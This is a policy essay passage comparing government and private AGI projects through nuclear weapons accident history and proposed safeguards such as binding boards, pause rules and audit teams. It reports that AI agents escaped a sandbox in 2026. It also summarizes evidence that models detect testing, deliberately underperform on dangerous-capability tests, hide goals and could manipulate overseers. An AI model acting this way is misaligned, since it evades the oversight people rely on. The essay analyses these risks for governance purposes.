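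The Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's program to automate scientific research with AI, is closer to a government project. Trump's order gave the department 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to demonstrate a first working version of its platform on at least one scientific problem. The order also requires the platform to meet federal standards for cybersecurity and for protecting classified information. Those standards mainly guard against intruders rather than against AI agents escaping, as happened in the accidents of 2026.

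The program does not yet have an accident record that can be compared with OpenAI's. It is only a year old, and its required yearly report need not mention accidents, so a report that mentions none would be weak evidence that none happened. A fair test would be for the department to search its agents' logs, as OpenAI did, and publish the results.

Military use has a longer history but mostly involves other kinds of software. The US military buys its most advanced language models from companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Failures in this work are likely to be classified, and the companies may not be free to discuss them.

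The best-documented failures come from older automated weapons. In February 1991 a Patriot air-defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. A small timing error in the software grew the longer the battery ran, and the battery had been running for about 100 hours. Israeli users had reported the problem two weeks earlier. The Army warned its units against very long running times but did not say how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

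In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq failed in the opposite way, shooting down a British and an American aircraft and killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust it. None of this software resembled a modern AI agent, and more recent air defenses are better. The failures are still relevant to how a military organization handles warnings and how closely its staff supervise a machine that is usually right.

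Israel's army has used AI that its own intelligence staff developed. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong, and that they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Because the system and the results of its checks are secret, outsiders can neither confirm nor rule out the officers' account.

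Civilian agencies have made serious mistakes with simpler systems. For years the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications to check for fraud. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and ordered many to repay large sums. The government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021. The agency faced no threat from a competitor and had a legal duty to treat people equally, but the parents found it very hard to learn why it had singled them out.

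### No state frontier laboratory

No government is known to run a laboratory that trains models as capable as the best in the world. Companies develop the leading American and Chinese models, although some of the Chinese companies have state investors. The nearest equivalents to a government laboratory of this kind are state-backed institutes such as the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Both have published capable systems, but they have generally trailed the leading companies.

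Companies have trained frontier models and had accidents with them, while governments have bought, tested and regulated those models, so there is no direct record to compare. The institute's accident in July is the closest comparison, but an accident rate can't be calculated from a single incident without a count of test runs.

A state could conceivably run a secret AI laboratory whose accidents would be missing from every public list, but the laboratory would be hard to hide for long. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, as much electricity as a city, and researchers whose colleagues would notice if they stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

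## What the record implies for a government AGI project

No state is known to run a frontier AI laboratory, so people who argue about a government AGI project have no direct example to reason from. Most start from the incentives of companies, the weaknesses of governments, or the rivalry between the United States and China, and they seldom discuss the accidents in nuclear weapons programs.

### For and against state control

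Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that no startup can handle superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He expects it to be a decisive military technology, and thinks a company lacks the chain of command to control it and the security to stop China from stealing it. He writes that special governance structures at AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested", while courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries. But he is "not confident" that a government project would be competent either.

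He uses the Manhattan Project mainly to show how a government can be slow to act and then mobilize. Officials took months to give Enrico Fermi only about $6,000 for his early research, but a few years later they were building whole cities. His essay also imagines decisions an AGI project might face, such as whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety results while a rival catches up. The government faced a very similar choice at Hanford in 1945, and it would not wait three months for the iodine-131 in the fuel to decay. A clear chain of command did not help, because the pressure to hurry came from the top.

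In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over the AI companies without paying their owners. He treats this as a question of sovereignty, since a few unelected people control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. He also attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if the model might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Governments have had custody of nuclear weapons since 1945, so accidents involving those weapons are an obvious test of his proposal, though his case is mostly about who should hold power.

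Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, opposes outright nationalization and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. He expects officials to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, which would weaken competition and threaten free speech. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Someone could accept all of this and still believe a government would have fewer accidents.

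Part-ownership has drawn interest from both left and right. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Trump called the idea of a partnership "a beautiful thing." The nuclear record has little bearing on part-ownership, because a government shareholder would collect some of the profits without necessarily changing how the companies test their models.

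### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single Western project with several competing ones in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They find it very unclear which would be better, but lean against a single project because it would concentrate power. With no competitors, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose misconduct, and a small group could more easily use the project to seize control of the country.

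They expect a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete. Without a merger, regulation could slow the companies down, and companies sometimes compete to look safer. The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling all the chips might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause later. But China might centralize in response, and it might be politically hard to stop a project founded to beat China.

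The American bomb program offers some mixed evidence on whether governments use a lead over rivals to improve safety. While the United States had a nuclear monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, Hanford let its fuel cool for longer and released much less iodine. The United States also had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1961, but the Strategic Air Command kept flying armed bombers after one broke up over Goldsboro that year.

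Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a national race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. If the technology gave its owner a decisive advantage, a rival might start a war to prevent that. A system that powerful would also be hard to control, and whoever did control it could overwhelm the democratic institutions the project was meant to protect. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the other would too.

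A small example with invented payoffs shows why trust matters. The numbers are how good each outcome is for one country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. If the country started a secret crash program, the rival would expect less restraint from it as soon as the rival's spies found out, and Soviet spies found out about the Manhattan Project well before Hiroshima. The argument fails if winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint, as people who favor a race roughly believe, because racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

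### Nuclear safety in the AI debate

Rebecca Gibbons comes closer to discussing the accident record when she compares AI safety with what the Defense Department calls "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. She concludes that surety looks much easier for weapons than for AI models, because AI companies make money by distributing their models widely and because OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July. She wants oversight that covers every developer. She also points out that voters choose a president, whom Congress can impeach, whereas AI executives answer to investors.

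Her comparison is probably right, but surety has been harder in practice than the official definition suggests. In August 2007 a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its crew believed carried no warheads. Nobody noticed the error for about 36 hours, even though the Air Force had been handling nuclear weapons for sixty years. An AGI might also be able to outwit its guards, which the missiles could not do.

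The wartime program also handled at least one catastrophic risk well. In 1942 its physicists wondered whether an atomic explosion could set off a nuclear reaction that burned through the whole atmosphere. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether such a reaction could produce energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it could not. So a secret state project did check, in the middle of a war, whether it might destroy the world. But the physicists could rely on equations that have no counterpart for an AI system's behavior.

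*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The studies fall into four areas: the early development of a new technology, international security, international agreements, and domestic safety regulation. None of these areas is the accident record of the weapons programs, and the studies of safety regulation draw mainly on civilian industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The debate has therefore largely neglected the weapons accidents, although this does not make them strong evidence.

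Hatz defends the analogy against critics who say nuclear weapons and AI are too different. She argues that a failed nuclear policy can serve as a warning, and that a successful one can be instructive if people understand why it would not work for AI. Using the nuclear record to predict AGI accident rates requires a closer analogy, because accidents must have similar causes in both cases.

### What changes when the hazard is software

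A stolen kilogram of plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory that inspectors can find by weighing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. This is one reason an essay in Foreign Affairs, summarized in Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, warns against treating nuclear controls as a template for AI. A sufficiently capable model might also copy itself to outside computers without a thief, and the copies could spread much further than the radioactive plume from Mayak.

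The risk of theft favors a government project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites research by RAND, a policy institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models. A state project could also keep its best model off the market. But heavy security at Los Alamos did not stop Klaus Fuchs from passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes from such leaks that a secret project cannot count on a long lead and should not leave its safety work until the end.

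Copying can also make repairs faster. The Air Force took sixteen years to act on Sandia's warning, partly because each new weapon took years to design and build. A developer can change or withdraw a model on its own servers within hours. The weapons program's long delays are therefore weaker evidence about AI, unless the developer has already lost control of some copies.

Unlike a bomb, an AI model might behave better when an inspector is watching. Anyone with the right instrument could have measured the iodine released at Hanford, but an AI model's test results may be misleading. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can detect when they are being tested, and warns that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities or hide its goals. Developers who try to train away bad behavior may only teach the model to conceal it.

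Secrecy is more dangerous if an AI system can conceal its own failures. Finding those failures may take several independent teams using different methods, and a classified project would have fewer people to draw on. This is an argument against secrecy more than against government ownership. A government could order its laboratory to admit outside testers, while METR, an independent evaluator, needs OpenAI's permission to test the company's systems.

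The nuclear programs learned a great deal from small accidents. Managers made their process plants much safer after 22 criticality accidents, and even the worst of these mainly endangered people at the plant or living nearby. If an AI project needed 22 accidents to learn as much, and each had a 5 percent chance of getting permanently out of control, the project would have only about a 32 percent chance of getting through all of them (0.95²²). At 1 percent each, the chance would be about 80 percent.

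A large accident might also come without a small one first. Los Alamos had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but the designers of its Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. When the bomb was tested at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, it yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so. Fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died months later.

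If early accidents can be catastrophic, a project's first years matter most. Those were the worst years at Hanford and Mayak, and the later safety improvements there matter less. This weakens the case for a hurried government project, but also the case for companies that expect to learn from accidents like those of 2026. Those accidents did at least give warning, but according to the Foreign Affairs essay, they probably won't create lasting political pressure because they caused no large-scale damage.

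Several private companies are racing to build AGI, whereas none was racing to build a bomb in the 1940s. These companies also keep secrets, so much of the harm that urgency and secrecy caused at the weapons plants could happen at them too. This makes the record a weaker argument against state control. A government that took over AGI development would probably also keep many of the same researchers, much as the Atomic Energy Commission kept its contractors.

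A single government project would have the clear advantage that it could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a careless domestic competitor would benefit. By contrast, Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy lets it lower its safeguards if a less careful developer is getting ahead. Foreign competition would remain, however, and governments also relax rules when they feel they are behind. The AI race is already putting pressure on nuclear safety. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes official efforts to loosen nuclear regulation so that reactors can supply power for AI sooner.

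### How far the record should move opinion

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these considerations. Let *H* be the claim that state control would make a serious AGI accident more likely than private control would. The rule is:

odds of *H* after seeing the record = odds before × P(record if *H* is true) / P(record if *H* is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Someone who starts at even odds (1 to 1) and uses a ratio of 1.5 ends at odds of 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent. A ratio of 3 gives 75 percent. The starting point matters at least as much as the ratio:

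| Belief in *H* before | After a ratio of 1.5 | After a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 27 percent | 43 percent |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 75 percent |
| 80 percent | 86 percent | 92 percent |

The likelihood ratio is small if the record would be unsurprising whether or not *H* is true. Any organization that rushed to make plutonium in the 1940s, with little experience and no outside regulator, would probably have had many accidents. If the chance of a record this bad is 90 percent when *H* is true and 60 percent when it is false, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 3 would require the second figure to be 30 percent, which means believing that careful state programs usually avoid such a record.

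Doubt about whether nuclear evidence applies to AI shrinks the ratio further. Suppose the ratio would be 3 (90 percent against 30 percent) if accidents in the two fields had similar causes, but there is only a 40 percent chance that they do. Otherwise the record tells us nothing about *H*, and its probability is 60 percent whether *H* is true or false. The ratio becomes:

(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.72 / 0.48 = 1.5

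Los Alamos, Hanford and the bomber crashes involved the same government and the same rivalry, and Mayak was part of the Soviet response to the American program, so these disasters should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence. Once we know that the programs were rushed and secretive, the fourth set of accidents adds much less than the first. Four independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would combine to about 5 and raise even odds to 84 percent, but these four overlap and should raise the odds by less. Hatz notes that historians have only one nuclear age to study and cannot see how it would have gone under different management.

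The calculation should also include Naval Reactors. If a safety record this good has a 20 percent chance of occurring when *H* is true and a 30 percent chance when *H* is false, the likelihood ratio is two thirds, which cancels a ratio of 1.5. Including it may give one exceptional program too much weight, but leaving it out would be worse.

These probabilities are guesses, and somewhat different ones could also be reasonable. A ratio of about 1.5 seems easier to justify than 3 for state ownership by itself. A ratio of 3 is more plausible for the narrower claim that a project making its own safety rules in secret is more dangerous than one answering to an independent body. Sandia's long wait, the contamination around Rocky Flats, and failures at private companies such as Tepco support that claim, though Naval Reactors counts against it too.

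### Would the proposed safeguards have helped?

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralized government AGI project safer if one happens, without taking a position on whether it should. She borrows many of her answers from nuclear institutions. The nuclear failures are a useful test of her proposals, because a safeguard that would not have worked at Hanford deserves some suspicion in an AGI project.

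Her most important proposal is a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions would bind the project. Congress would let it approve or block training at a new scale and internal use of a new model. Irreversible steps would need more than a simple majority. She models part of the appointment process on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only advise. She also cites the Interim Committee of 1945, which took advice on the bomb from four physicists but did not make them full members.

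A board with binding authority could have ended the long dispute over the short-range missiles on alert bombers by ordering the ban itself. Vacancies on the safety board did not stop the Department of Energy from working. But if an AGI project needed the board's vote to begin its next training run, the president would have a strong reason to appoint members quickly, and also a reason to choose members who would approve it.

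Such a board would still need the expertise to recognize hazards. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that expertise in catastrophic AI risk is much less established than expertise in nuclear safety, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in the field. At Tokaimura, the regulator's power to refuse a license did little good because the regulator did not recognize the hazard.

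She also proposes a channel for dissent. An employee or contractor who thought the project was taking a dangerous step could complain anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to resolve the complaint. She models this on a Nuclear Regulatory Commission process in which three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review a technical disagreement, and the employee can appeal. Current law may not protect people who use such a channel, so she proposes changing it.

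In 1945, the atomic scientists had no effective channel for dissent. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed their objections. Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but it never reached President Truman. A formal channel would have delivered it, though Truman might well have made the same decision. Glenn Fowler delivered Sandia's warning in 1974, but officials still delayed. Requiring officials to resolve his complaint, especially by a deadline, would have helped him more than another way to submit it. Slotin's case is harder to address because he chose the dangerous method himself and already knew what his colleagues thought of it.

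Warnings must also reach the right people quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a version of CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Teams would also report on a regular schedule, whenever they greatly increased the computing power behind a model, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predetermined list. A fixed list like this might have kept Sandia better informed about mishaps with its weapons.

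Under Hastings-Woodhouse's pause rules, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a single designated person, who would have no contact with the model so that it could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. This resembles the rule on aircraft carriers that lets the lowest-ranking sailor stop a landing. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that someone could abuse the rule to sabotage the project, but short pauses would cause little delay. If 1,000 people could stop the work and each did so mistakenly once every ten years, the project would have about 100 false alarms a year. If each pause lasted an hour, the project would lose a little over 1 percent of its time.

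Restarting would be harder than stopping, because the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that going ahead is safe enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Some weapons plants resumed work within hours or days of a criticality accident, and requiring a safety case addresses that weakness. If Los Alamos had needed one for Kelley's plant in 1958, its managers would have had to justify using a wide tank until the following summer.

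But Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rule would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A government that had started the project to beat China would be tempted to waive the rule. An emergency stop would not have prevented Hanford's iodine releases either, because the people in charge had accepted them. Only a board with the power to forbid the releases would have made a difference, and in 1945 it would have had to use that power during a world war.

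She proposes two separate audit teams. One would check whether the project followed its own safety rules and whether those rules worked. The other would estimate the risk of catastrophe before each major step but have no say in whether to proceed. This would avoid the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. A separate risk team might also have challenged the overconfident briefing Eisenhower received on accidental detonations.

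The audit team could have a special inspector general with the right to demand documents. That would be stronger than an ordinary internal office, but it might not survive a determined president. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Nearly all of these safeguards inform officials, and few inform the public. Informing officials would do little about hazards they already understand and tolerate, as happened at Hanford. An inspector general would report to Congress twice a year, and a public version would follow within 60 days, omitting anything that could threaten national security. In 1945 that exception would have covered Hanford's iodine figures, because they could have revealed its plutonium output.
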